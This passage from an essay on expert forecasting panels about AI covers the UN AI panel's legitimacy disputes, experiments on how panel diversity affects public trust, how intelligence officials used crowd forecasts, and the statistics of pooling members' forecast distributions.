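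The objections had little to do with diversity. The United States, which had two nationals on the list, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Changing the mix of countries would not have answered the American objection, and the seat that troubled Ukraine widened the panel's geographical range.

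Even supporters had different ideas of what would make the panel legitimate. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and several other countries, stressed scientific excellence and independence. Britain also wanted the panel to be able to reflect diverse perspectives, and asked its members to publish rules for handling disagreement. China and Iran wanted the panel to take account of developing countries' experience and needs.

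The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes an earlier dispute about governments' role in the panel. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Close ties to governments could make the panel more legitimate to developing countries but less credible to richer ones, the kind of tension that Cash and colleagues describe.

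Independence from companies was less controversial among governments but hasn't been easy to achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Balancing nationalities doesn't balance sources of money, though members do have to disclose their interests.

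The UN panel assesses existing research without prescribing policy. It doesn't make scored forecasts, so it can't show whether its diversity improves accuracy. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Announcing the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) quoted co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is a judgement about the evidence, and it can't be scored because it has no probability or deadline.

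### The "fairly balanced" rule

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 instead requires the membership of federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions they perform. A committee with members from forty countries could still break this rule if they all held the same view.

Balancing points of view affects a panel's forecast much more directly than balancing nationalities, because members' views largely determine their forecasts. Suppose 90% of qualified forecasters put an event at 20% and the other 10% put it at 80%. A panel with the same split has a mean forecast of 26%, while one with equal numbers from each side has a mean of 50%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the event. A panel can give both sides a fair hearing without giving them equal weight in the aggregate.

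The reference to functions can be used to argue that a committee with a technical job needs only technical members. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), consumer groups complained that a food-safety committee had no consumer advocates. They lost, but the three appeal judges disagreed. One thought the committee was balanced enough for its technical work, another thought the courts had no usable standard to apply, and the third sided with the consumer groups.

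### Three hard cases

An education ministry in 2022 might have planned its mathematics courses around the tournament experts' 8.6% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by the deadline. The experts might have been chosen fairly and deserved a hearing, and one surprise doesn't prove that 8.6% was a bad forecast. But if events the panel considers unlikely keep happening, a fair process is no reason to keep believing it. Estlund's jury analogy doesn't help here. A jailer can have a duty to carry out a mistaken verdict, but nobody has a duty to believe a mistaken forecast. Greater trust also makes the panel's errors more harmful, since more people act on them.

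Cash and colleagues compared how people used El Niño forecasts in two regions. In the US-affiliated Pacific islands, a forecasting centre met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, used their local data, and produced forecasts for particular places. In southern Africa, no equivalent organisation connected forecasters with users. Farmers there often received forecasts late, didn't know how to interpret them and might have lacked the means to act on them. An institute based in New York tried to fill the gap but struggled because it was foreign. More southern African forecasters might have eased that last problem, but even a representative panel would do little for farmers who heard about a drought after planting.

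An organiser can balance a panel and still choose members who will reach a set conclusion. Suppose she wants the panel to predict rapid AI progress. She has 400 qualified candidates, and in every region, profession and party, half put the chance of rapid progress at 30% and half at 70%. She can fill forty seats with a perfect balance of regions, professions and parties while choosing only people who say 70%. The panel's mean will be 70%, although the candidates' mean is 50%.

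LEAP's results suggest that an organiser could easily meet any professional quota and still choose the opinions she wants, because a person's profession barely predicts their forecast. She would need to know the candidates' opinions in advance, but many AI experts have published theirs. The panel might have high perceived legitimacy until someone compared its members with the candidates she rejected. The "fairly balanced" rule would address the problem directly, but someone would still have to decide what range of views is fair. LEAP avoided that decision for the policy part of its original sampling frame by picking think-tank researchers at random, so the organisers could not select those individuals by opinion.

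## Whether diverse panels are trusted more

Researchers can already test whether diversity raises a panel's perceived legitimacy. They can describe a panel to a large sample of people, randomly vary its members while keeping everything else the same, and ask people how much they trust it. Several teams have done this, mostly with panels that advise or investigate rather than forecast.

In *Beyond Neutrality*, Zenklusen, Krishnan and Bertsou report two experiments on expert panels in the UK, with 2,503 participants in the first and at least 3,000 in the second. They preregistered both, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They varied socioeconomic diversity by changing which towns and cities the panel members came from, and professional diversity by changing the range of disciplines on the panel. Both kinds of diversity raised trust, though less among right-leaning participants.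 People from lower socioeconomic backgrounds trusted the panels less overall.

The gains in trust may have been small. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and with 2,503 people split evenly between two versions of a panel, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation can be statistically significant. Still, LEAP's four professions gave much the same forecasts, so including all four probably did little for accuracy, but the result for disciplines suggests that it may have made the panel easier to trust.

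### Race and gender on a UN panel

Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, tested race and gender together. In August 2019, they asked 2,557 US adults to imagine that the UN refugee agency had sent eight experts to investigate the treatment of refugees waiting in Mexico to enter the United States. Each respondent saw photographs of one of four panels. Half then read that the panel had found substantial evidence that women and children were being mistreated, and the other half read that it had found none and was satisfied. The table shows what share of respondents rated each panel as fair and what share trusted it.

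| Panel | Fair | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| All white, all male | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| Mixed race, all male | 41.9% | 49.0% |
| All white, mixed gender | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| Mixed race, mixed gender | 52.4% | 54.3% |

Chow and Han conclude that a panel needs both racial and gender diversity to gain legitimacy. Their fairness ratings support this, since mixing both added 13.5 points, while mixing race alone added 3.0 and gender alone 2.6. The trust ratings support it much less, because mixing both added 11.8 points, only slightly more than the sum of the gains from race alone (6.5) and gender alone (3.3). Only about 640 people saw each panel, so a difference of up to 5 points could easily be due to chance. An organiser who can improve the balance on only one dimension may still gain some legitimacy.

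The setting probably favoured a large effect. Respondents saw the members' faces, whereas someone who reads a forecast in a newspaper may see only a median and the word "experts". Chow and Han also chose refugee policy partly because race is prominent in that debate, and they don't claim the effect would hold for military and security issues. AI policy touches on security as well as jobs and discrimination, so it's unclear which kind of issue it resembles.

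### Does the gain survive an unwelcome conclusion?

People's views of the UN panel's fairness depended more on its conclusion than on its members. Among Democrats, 58% thought the panel was fair when it criticised the United States, and only 28% did when it didn't. Among Republicans, 39% thought it was fair when it was critical, and 65% did when it wasn't. These differences of 30 and 26 points are about twice the gain from replacing the all-white, all-male panel with the fully mixed one.

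Diversity raised the fairness rating after both reports, by 9.8 points when the panel was critical and 16.8 when it wasn't. Chow and Han treat the uncritical report as less welcome because respondents as a whole rated its outcome lower. After the uncritical report, 57.3% of people who saw the fully mixed panel agreed that the outcome was good for Americans, compared with 44.2% of those who saw the all-white, all-male panel. After the critical report, the panel's make-up made no significant difference to this rating. Chow and Han infer that diversity helps people accept conclusions they dislike.

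But Republicans liked the uncritical report and showed no significant gain from diversity on any measure. The evidence that diversity makes bad news easier to accept therefore probably comes from Democrats and independents. The result for Republicans is also uncertain. If they made up a third of the sample, only about 210 of them saw each panel, and a comparison of that size would fail to detect a true gain of 10 points about half the time.

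In one experiment, the mix of academic and industry scientists on imaginary advisory boards to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no effect on how legitimate people thought the boards were or how satisfied they were with them. In 2017, the agency had restricted which academic scientists could serve on its main advisory boards, and critics called this a way to favour industry. *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020) varied the mix in scenarios based on real EPA deliberations. Participants did suspect the industry-dominated boards of wanting to protect business. They gave higher ratings for both legitimacy and satisfaction when a board recommended stricter control of risks.

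If people judge AI panels in the same way, those who want strict regulation will find a panel less legitimate when it forecasts a low risk of catastrophe, whoever its members are. Making the panel more diverse wouldn't solve that problem unless it also changed the forecast.

In Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, 1,308 people in Ireland said in late 2022 whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each then read one of six versions of a story in which parliament had decided against their wishes. In five versions, parliament's decision matched an earlier recommendation from a mini-public, a group of randomly selected citizens who discuss an issue and suggest a policy.

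People rated the process about 0.6 standard deviations fairer when the mini-public closely mirrored the population than when parliament decided alone, and their willingness to accept the decision rose by about the same amount. So a representative panel can make an unwelcome decision more acceptable. But the gain in fairness fell by about half if the mini-public had 5 percentage points too many graduates, or 5 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income. About two-fifths of the gain remained with 20 points too many graduates, and none with 20 points too many people who disagreed. Even respondents with degrees disliked having too many graduates.

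LEAP had a comparable skew before weighting, with people tied to Effective Altruism over-represented by 14 percentage points. Weighting corrected this, but a critic could still quote the raw figure. The skew might do less damage than those in the experiment. Germann's respondents read exactly how unbalanced each mini-public was, whereas real imbalances in Irish citizens' assemblies have received little public attention. An expert panel also doesn't claim to mirror the population, so people may not hold it to that standard.

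If people trust a panel more when its members share their opinions, the panel has a difficult choice, because mirroring those opinions would change its forecast. On LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours, a panel whose opinions matched the public's would presumably have forecast about 10% instead of the experts' 18%. Adding members from more towns or disciplines seems a safer way to gain trust, since it needn't change the forecast.

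### What people look for in an expert

Experiments about individual experts can compare more characteristics at once. In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) showed 1,005 US adults five pairs of imaginary scientists and asked them to choose one from each pair for a local advisory board. They randomly varied each scientist's sex, race, field and workplace, and also showed half the respondents the scientists' political party. Because the characteristics vary independently, this method, called a conjoint experiment, can show how much each one affects people's choices.

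Among respondents who weren't shown a scientist's party, field mattered most. They were 16 to 31 percentage points more likely to choose a physicist, medical scientist or environmental scientist than an economist, and 9 points more likely to choose someone from a university than someone from government. Race and sex had very small effects overall, partly because some preferences cancelled out. Being a woman raised a scientist's chances of being chosen by 8 points among Democrats and lowered them by 6 among Republicans.

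This is awkward for LEAP, which gives economists a quarter of its weight. Economists may know more about AI and jobs than physicists do, but the public seems to find their advice less convincing. The experiment didn't include computer scientists, so it can't show how convincing the public would find the rest of LEAP's panel.

Respondents gave less weight to a scientist's field and workplace when they could see the scientist's party. Overall they preferred independents. Democrats liked Democratic and independent scientists about equally, while Republicans favoured only Republicans. An organiser could therefore add well-known Republicans to reassure Republican readers, but might lose some trust among Democrats. Sonmez and colleagues asked about one scientist at a time, so their results don't show whether people would prefer a panel split equally between the parties to one whose members keep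 their politics private.

People's trust in an expert can depend more on her opinions than on her qualifications. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) tested how 498 people judged experts whose opinions they didn't know. The topics ranged from skincare to police brutality. The participants' priorities were fairly sensible. Long research experience raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. A degree from a famous university raised it by only 0.11, and a large social media following by 0.09.

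They then told 1,776 people about a researcher who had written a bestseller on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience, or a mechanical engineering degree and little experience. Some participants also learned whether the researcher was pro-choice or pro-life. Agreeing with the participant raised trust more than twice as much as being qualified did. People trusted the engineer who agreed with them more than the doctor who didn't, with average ratings of 5.05 and 4.01. Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased.

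Publishing members' qualifications wouldn't entirely remove this bias. Participants all read the same facts about the researcher, but those who agreed with the researcher also credited them with longer study of the topic and a more relevant background than those who disagreed did. Qualifications still helped when participants disagreed with the researcher, including among those with the strongest convictions.

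Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because it divides people into two camps. A forecast of AI-assisted work hours is unlikely to provoke such strong feelings, so their result seems more relevant to questions such as whether AI will cause mass unemployment or a catastrophe, where a probability can sound like support for a policy. A panel member who gives a high probability may lose some readers' trust before they consider her reasons.

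### When experts take unexpected sides

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) showed in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn’t, and Why?* how experts' apparent values affect disagreement among the people who listen to them. Their experiment with 1,538 US adults concerned mandatory vaccination of schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read no arguments. Others read one argument on each side, either with no named source or attributed to two fictional professors. Photographs and book titles hinted at the professors' values. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

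The table compares "traditional individualists", who favour established social roles and personal responsibility, with "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility. The figures are model estimates of how risky each type of participant thought the vaccine was, on a four-point scale.

| What participants read | Traditional individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
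|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without sources | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each professor on the expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each professor on the unexpected side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both professors equally close to the participant's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Disagreement was greatest when each professor took the side that his values suggested. It nearly disappeared when the professors swapped sides, so that the one who shared a participant's values argued against what that participant would normally believe. But both groups of participants then thought the vaccine riskier than people who had read no arguments did.

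A conservative reader may take a forecast more seriously if a conservative on the panel made it, especially one that conservatives tend to reject. This is a reason for political diversity, but none of the experiments on whole panels tested it. An organiser also can't honestly plan for it. If she recruits a conservative because she knows he will give the forecast that progressives expect, she is choosing the panel's conclusion.

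She can recruit members without regard to their opinions and then publish the forecasts by political group. If politics barely predicts the forecasts, as profession barely did in LEAP, readers will find people who share their politics on both sides of each question. That situation is closest to the bottom row of the table, where the gap was 0.50 instead of 0.83. If politics predicts the forecasts well, publishing them by group could widen disagreement, as in the third row.

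### Trust in AI scientists

AI panels start with a disadvantage in public trust. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, analysed national surveys of US adults, the latest of which had 1,716 respondents in February 2025. On a five-point scale, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in competence was smaller, at 3.65 against 3.91. For sharing the respondent's values, AI scientists averaged 2.67, against 3.19.

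So people doubt AI scientists' motives and values more than their ability, and recruiting more eminent ones probably wouldn't increase trust much. LEAP gives half its experts' weight to computer scientists and people from the AI industry. Members from other fields might reassure the public, although economists may not. The survey asked about AI scientists' work in general, and people may still trust them to predict AI test scores but not AI's effects on society. Respondents were most negative about unintended consequences.

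Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their opinions of AI scientists than in their opinions of other scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI science 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the overall scale. The gap was 0.85 for science in general and, in a 2023 survey, 1.32 for climate science. Political balance might therefore increase trust in an AI panel less than in a climate panel. That could change if AI becomes more partisan, and Walter and colleagues' data are already nearly two years old.

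### What officials need before they use a forecast

Policymakers are a different audience because they can ask how a forecast was made and need a reason to spend time on it. They mostly ignored the project that provides the best evidence on what they require.

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, where staff traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test and the market price served as the crowd's estimate of the probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the agencies' forecasting projects. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. None of the interviewees knew of a finished report that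 used forecasts from the public tournament that first identified superforecasters.

The researchers sorted the interviewees' explanations into five categories, and one person could give several:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
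| Lack of transparency | 8% |

"Bureaucratic politics" meant that analysts had nothing to gain from citing the market and no office was responsible for getting people to use it. One interviewee thought analysts feared having a record of their mistakes. Another explained the lack of interest by saying that few major foreign policy decisions depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Many who mentioned lack of interest thought a senior official could overcome it by asking for the forecasts.

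The five obstacles didn't include a lack of diversity. The researchers had chosen these categories in advance, but they also recorded suggestions that didn't fit them, which were mostly about better questions, training and making the platform more enjoyable. The market's forecasters were intelligence staff, so working in the same institutions as their audience wasn't enough to make the audience listen. One interviewee thought the market threatened the hierarchy by giving junior and senior analysts an equal say. A panel that mixes ministers' usual advisers with unknown outsiders might meet the same resistance.

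When Samotin and colleagues asked officials what information should accompany a crowd forecast, most answers were about the method, but several officials wanted to know how many forecasters took part, who they were or what they knew about the subject. Others wanted the evidence, the reasons for the forecast or the crowd's past results. Everyone supported inviting allied countries to take part. The reasons they gave included different assumptions, different blind spots and checks on bias, which all concern accuracy. None of the quoted reasons was that allies would find the forecasts more legitimate.

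The interviewees may have liked crowd forecasting more than their colleagues did, because the researchers found most of them through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts. They could also be wrong about why their organisations ignored something.

Officials who doubted the market's accuracy also had some reason to. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that the market's forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, while analysts usually had to answer the questions they were given. The Institute for Progress found that a well-known claim that top amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30% also rested on an uneven comparison, because the study had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method. In a fairer comparison, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant.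 Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence was warning of a very high risk of invasion, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus still put the chance below 50%.

Advice on getting forecasts used focuses on fitting them to decisions. The think tank CNAS (2017) studied a State Department bureau that tried forecasting tournaments, and recommended updating forecasts continuously and building them into a decision-making framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a formal way for policymakers to request forecasts, training for senior leaders, and displays of forecasters' reasoning and disagreements. At a June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.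 Juliette Kayyem, a former Department of Homeland Security official, wanted forecasts to inform her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what follows.

An organiser whose audience is a ministry may gain more by adding someone who knows which decisions the ministry faces than by improving the panel's social balance. That person could write questions without making forecasts.

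### Is a record of accuracy more persuasive?

Participants in these studies never had to choose between a diverse panel and one with a better record, so the relative effect of diversity and record on trust is unknown. A good record may help. In the experiment by Güngör and colleagues, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust in an expert on stock investments about as much as having a finance degree instead of one in classics. Participants may have taken the wealth as proof that the expert's predictions had made money, though wealth is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

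Nearly half the officials interviewed thought that more people would have used crowd forecasts if they had known how well the forecasts worked. But one interviewee thought that a few stories about accurate forecasts that had influenced senior policymakers would be more convincing than any rigorous study of accuracy. A panel that relied on such stories could mislead people, because even a poor forecaster will have a few impressive successes to describe.

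A track record probably won't make people trust a forecast they dislike as much as one they like. In the abortion experiment, qualifications raised trust on both sides but didn't make it equal. The same may be true of Brier scores, and few people know what those scores mean.

None of the experiments asked people to judge a forecast about AI. The panel experiments also didn't measure whether people changed their own expectations, which a forecast is supposed to help them do. Someone might rate a panel as fair and then ignore its forecast. Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024), in *I know best*, measured such changes more directly with a representative sample. Participants predicted unemployment and inflation, with money at stake, and could then change their predictions when experts or other participants disagreed with them.

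The Forecasting Research Institute could adapt this method for AI with LEAP's public sample. Members would give their own forecast, see the experts' median forecast and decide whether to revise. The Institute could tell a random half about the range of professions on the panel, and tell a separately drawn random half how accurate the panel's past forecasts had been. With 1,400 people, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from either piece of information. The experiment would also show whether people revise less when the experts' forecast is unwelcome.

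## When new members widen the spread of forecasts

An organiser who recruits people with different information or models should expect their forecasts to lie further apart. A critic may say this shows the panel has become less certain, while a supporter may say it has become more honest. To settle the disagreement, they first have to specify which spread they mean, because "spread" can refer to three quantities that can move in different directions.

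The "spread" of a panel's forecasts can mean the distance between the members' central forecasts. It can also mean the width of the pooled distribution, which is the average of the members' full probability distributions and so includes each member's own uncertainty as well as their disagreement. People also use "spread" for the sampling error of the average, which is how much the panel's mean would typically change if the organiser drew another panel of the same size from the same population.

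The sampling error of a panel's mean forecast can shrink as the panel grows, even if its members disagree more. If eight members' forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the sampling error of their mean is about 3/√8, or 1.1 points. For 80 members with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, it is about 0.9, so the larger panel's mean is more stable even though its forecasts are nearly three times as spread out. A panel of hundreds can have a very stable median that is still inaccurate, as when LEAP's experts were 19 points too low on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard).

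Murphy and colleagues report three ranges for the share of US work hours that AI will assist with in 2030. They look interchangeable but describe different things:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' central forecasts |
| 9% to 28% | The median of the experts' low figures and the median of their high figures |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the pooled distribution |

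The top row measures disagreement, the middle row gives an idea of a typical expert's own uncertainty, and the bottom row combines the two. None of them measures the sampling error of the 18% median.

### Own uncertainty and disagreement

The law of total variance splits the width of a pooled distribution into two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the members' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

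Here a member's central forecast is the mean of her distribution. The law can be derived by picking a member at random and then drawing an outcome from her distribution. The difference between the outcome and the pool's mean is the difference between the outcome and her mean, plus the difference between her mean and the pool's. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a product, and the product averages zero because outcomes drawn from her distribution average to her mean.

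LEAP's members give only three percentiles, so the Institute fits a smooth curve to each member's answers and averages the curves. The curves are partly guesswork, because members don't say what they expect below their 25th percentile or above their 75th. Disagreement makes up 51% of the variance across all questions that allow a range, but its share varies with the question and the deadline. For work hours, the pool's standard deviation rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while disagreement's share rises from 35% to 47%. For AI-discovered drugs, disagreement's share falls from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

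If every expert had the same central forecast for work hours in 2030 and kept her own uncertainty, the pool's variance would fall by about half, but its standard deviation would fall only from 22 points to about 16.

The split is very different in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists about US economic growth and four other outcomes. For growth in 2030, the economists' own uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the pool's variance and disagreement between them for 16%. Across the five outcomes and two dates, disagreement accounts for 7% to 40% of the variance, and its share is larger for 2050 than for 2030 for every outcome.

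This comparison doesn't show that economists agree more than LEAP's wider mix of experts. Forecasters of growth can all start from the same long statistical record, whereas generative AI at work has almost none. The economists' survey also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles instead of LEAP's 25th and 75th, fitted different curves, and dropped forecasts that contradicted the same person's answers about AI scenarios.

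The economists in the survey gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast growth both overall and assuming rapid progress. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario makes up 16.1% of the pool's variance, while disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up only 0.3%. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a 20% chance or more and another quarter gave it less than 7%, but this difference hardly affected their growth forecasts. An organiser who wants a wider range of views on growth would therefore do better to look for people with unusual ideas about what capable AI does to an economy than for people with unusual views on how fast AI will progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues concede that two economists might imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, so some of the 16.1% may be disagreement about AI.

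### Two newcomers at 38%

Suppose eight members forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist with. Their central forecasts average 18% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each member gives their own forecast a standard deviation of 4 points. The pool's variance is 16 + 9 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5 points.

Two newcomers join. Both say 38%, with the same stated uncertainty of 4. The pool's mean rises to 22%, which is on average 4 points above the original members and 16 below the newcomers. The variance of the central forecasts becomes

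0.8 × (9 + 4²) + 0.2 × 16² = 71.2,

and adding the members' own 16 gives 87.2, a standard deviation of about 9.3. Disagreement's share of the variance has gone from 36% to 82%.

The Brier score can't judge a whole distribution for a quantity, but the log score can. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, an outcome y scores

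ln(s√(2π)) + (y − m)²/(2s²).

The left-hand term penalises width. The right-hand term penalises a miss, but less severely if the forecast was wide.

This comparison treats both pools as bell curves, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 30%, the original pool scores 5.41 and the wider one 3.52, so the newcomers have improved the forecast. If the outcome is 18%, the original pool scores 2.53 and the wider one 3.24, so they have made it worse. The wider curve scores worse for any outcome between about 9% and 24% and better for any outcome outside that range. If the original eight were right about their uncertainty, the outcome would fall inside that range 83% of the time. Widening therefore reduces accuracy only where outcomes really do fall as close to the forecasts as the narrow pool implied.

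A single bell curve is a poor picture of the ten-member pool, though. The true pool has one hump near 18%, another near 38%, and a dip around 30%, where hardly anyone expected the outcome to be. Keeping the bell curve for the original eight but giving the newcomers their own hump changes the scores:

| Outcome | Original eight | Ten, as one bell curve | Ten, with two humps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2.53 | 3.24 | 2.75 |
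| 30% | 5.41 | 3.52 | 5.07 |
| 38% | 10.53 | 4.62 | 3.91 |

The newcomers still help at 30%, but only slightly, and the harm at 18% is much smaller. The original members still supply 80% of the pool, so the density at any outcome is at least 80% of what it was. The log score therefore can't worsen by more than −ln 0.8, or 0.22, however bad the newcomers' forecasts are. The gain can be far larger, as the bottom row shows. With these numbers, the newcomers improve the average log score if outcomes follow their forecasts on about one question in 30 and follow the original eight's on the rest.

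This is a good argument for admitting people with unusual views, but it applies only to panels that publish and score the whole pool. A panel that publishes only its mean lacks this protection. When the outcome is 18%, the squared error of the mean rises from 0 to 16, and newcomers with more extreme forecasts would increase it further, so the newcomer condition applies in full. The log score also penalises forecasters unusually heavily when events surprise them. LEAP's S-score penalises a miss in proportion to its size, which would reduce the gain in the newcomers' best case.

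### When a pool is too wide

In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) say a good forecast should "maximize sharpness, subject to calibration". It should be as narrow as possible while outcomes still fall within its ranges as often as they should, so a wide forecast isn't good in itself. A pool is overconfident if its forecasts are too narrow for its record and underconfident if they are too wide.

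Pooling good forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calls a forecast realistic if its average score is as good as the forecast implies. If the score is squared error, a realistic member's average score equals the variance she states. Krüger proves that a pool of realistic forecasts is underconfident by exactly twice the disagreement among them. The result holds for a family of scores that includes the Brier score but not the log score.

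Disagreement makes the pool look less certain but makes its mean more accurate, as can be shown for squared error. Let W be the average of the members' own variances and D the variance of their central forecasts. The pool's stated variance is W + D. By the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the pool's mean is the members' average squared error minus D. For realistic members, that is W − D on average, which is 2D less than the pool's stated variance. If the original eight were realistic, their pool would have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, but its mean would typically miss by only √7, or 2.6 points.

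The same algebra can reveal overconfidence before any question resolves. An average squared error can't be negative, so W − D can't be either. If members typically disagree by more than their stated uncertainties, those uncertainties can't all be realistic. In the ten-member panel, D is 71.2 and W is 16. If the members disagreed that much on most questions, they would have to be badly overconfident on average.

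LEAP's experts are close to this limit. Disagreement accounts for 51% of their pooled variance, so D is slightly larger than W. Taken literally, this means that the experts would be slightly overconfident on average even if the mean of their forecasts were always exactly right, and any error in that mean would make them more overconfident. On work hours in 2030, D is slightly smaller than W, and the experts can be realistic only if their mean is typically within about 5 points of the outcome on forecasts of that kind. These results depend on the tails of the fitted curves, and longer tails would allow for larger errors in the mean. The economists who forecast growth are well within the limit, because their own uncertainty is five times their disagreement.

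The extra width from pooling is useful if members are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, credits Hora with showing in 2004 that a pool can be better calibrated than overconfident individuals. It also warns that a pool of overconfident experts may stay overconfident if they are too similar. The pool's width is exactly right when the members' average squared error is W + 2D. For that to hold, the original eight would have to miss typically by 5.8 points while stating 4, and the panel of ten by 12.6 points, more than three times what its members state.

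An organiser therefore needs to know how far her members' errors exceed their stated uncertainty. On AI, the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) and Cybench suggest that overconfidence is the more likely fault. But both concern the speed of AI progress, so they are hardly separate tests. If she widened the pool for every question because of these misses, her forecasts of electricity use or employment might become too vague.

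The organiser could also correct the pool's width afterwards. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a method that passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through a curve with two adjustable settings. Setting both to 1 leaves the pool unchanged, and other values can narrow or widen it. But she has to choose the settings using resolved questions, and settings that suited eight like-minded members may not suit the panel after two dissenters join.

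### Keeping disagreement or averaging it away

The Vincent average, or quantile average, is an alternative to pooling. It combines distributions by taking the mean of the members' 10th percentiles, the mean of their medians, and so on for every percentile. It has the same mean as the pool and never a larger variance, as *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* notes.

The difference can be large. If the ten members all state bell curves with a standard deviation of 4, their quantile average is a bell curve centred on 22% with a standard deviation of 4. This combined forecast is narrower than the original pool, even though two people who disagree with everyone else have joined. If the outcome is 18%, its log score is 2.81, slightly worse than the two-humped pool's 2.75. If the outcome is 30%, it scores 4.31, clearly better than the pool's 5.07. If the outcome is 38%,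 where two members centred their forecasts, it scores a very poor 10.31.

Howerton and colleagues studied whether to pool or average forecasts of epidemics, where modellers often can't learn from outcomes which method works better. A projection may assume a lockdown that never happens, or a hospital may have to order beds before the data arrive. Forecasts of AI in 2040 pose the same problem. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the organiser decide what the disagreement means. She should pool the forecasts and keep the disagreement if each describes a different way the future might go, but average them to remove noise if they are all estimates of one underlying distribution.

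One clear case of noise in LEAP came from a third-wave question about how much of their classroom time US schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring tools. Murphy and colleagues left the answers out of their analysis because forecasters had read the question in opposing ways. Pooling the answers would have made this misunderstanding look like uncertainty about schools.

Before the organiser decides how to combine the ten forecasts, she should ask the newcomers why they said 38%. They may have counted any hour in which a worker's email program suggests a word. If so, she should correct the definition and ask everyone again. Or they may expect employers to build AI into all office software within a few years. That is a different model of how firms adopt technology, and averaging the forecasts would lose what she recruited the newcomers to contribute.

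Some common safeguards automatically discard the added spread. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which narrows the result. Dropping two values at each end would remove both newcomers over almost the whole range. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme form of exterior trimming, and the newcomers would raise the panel's median central forecast by only about a point. They also describe interior trimming, which drops the middle values and widens the result. It suits panels whose members are overconfident and make forecasts that are too close together, but an organiser would have trouble explaining to the public why she had ignored the most typical forecasts.

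### How readers react to ranges and disputes

Readers seem to react differently to a range than to a dispute, even when both describe the same uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. The figures concerned present facts, such as migration, so readers might respond differently to a forecast.

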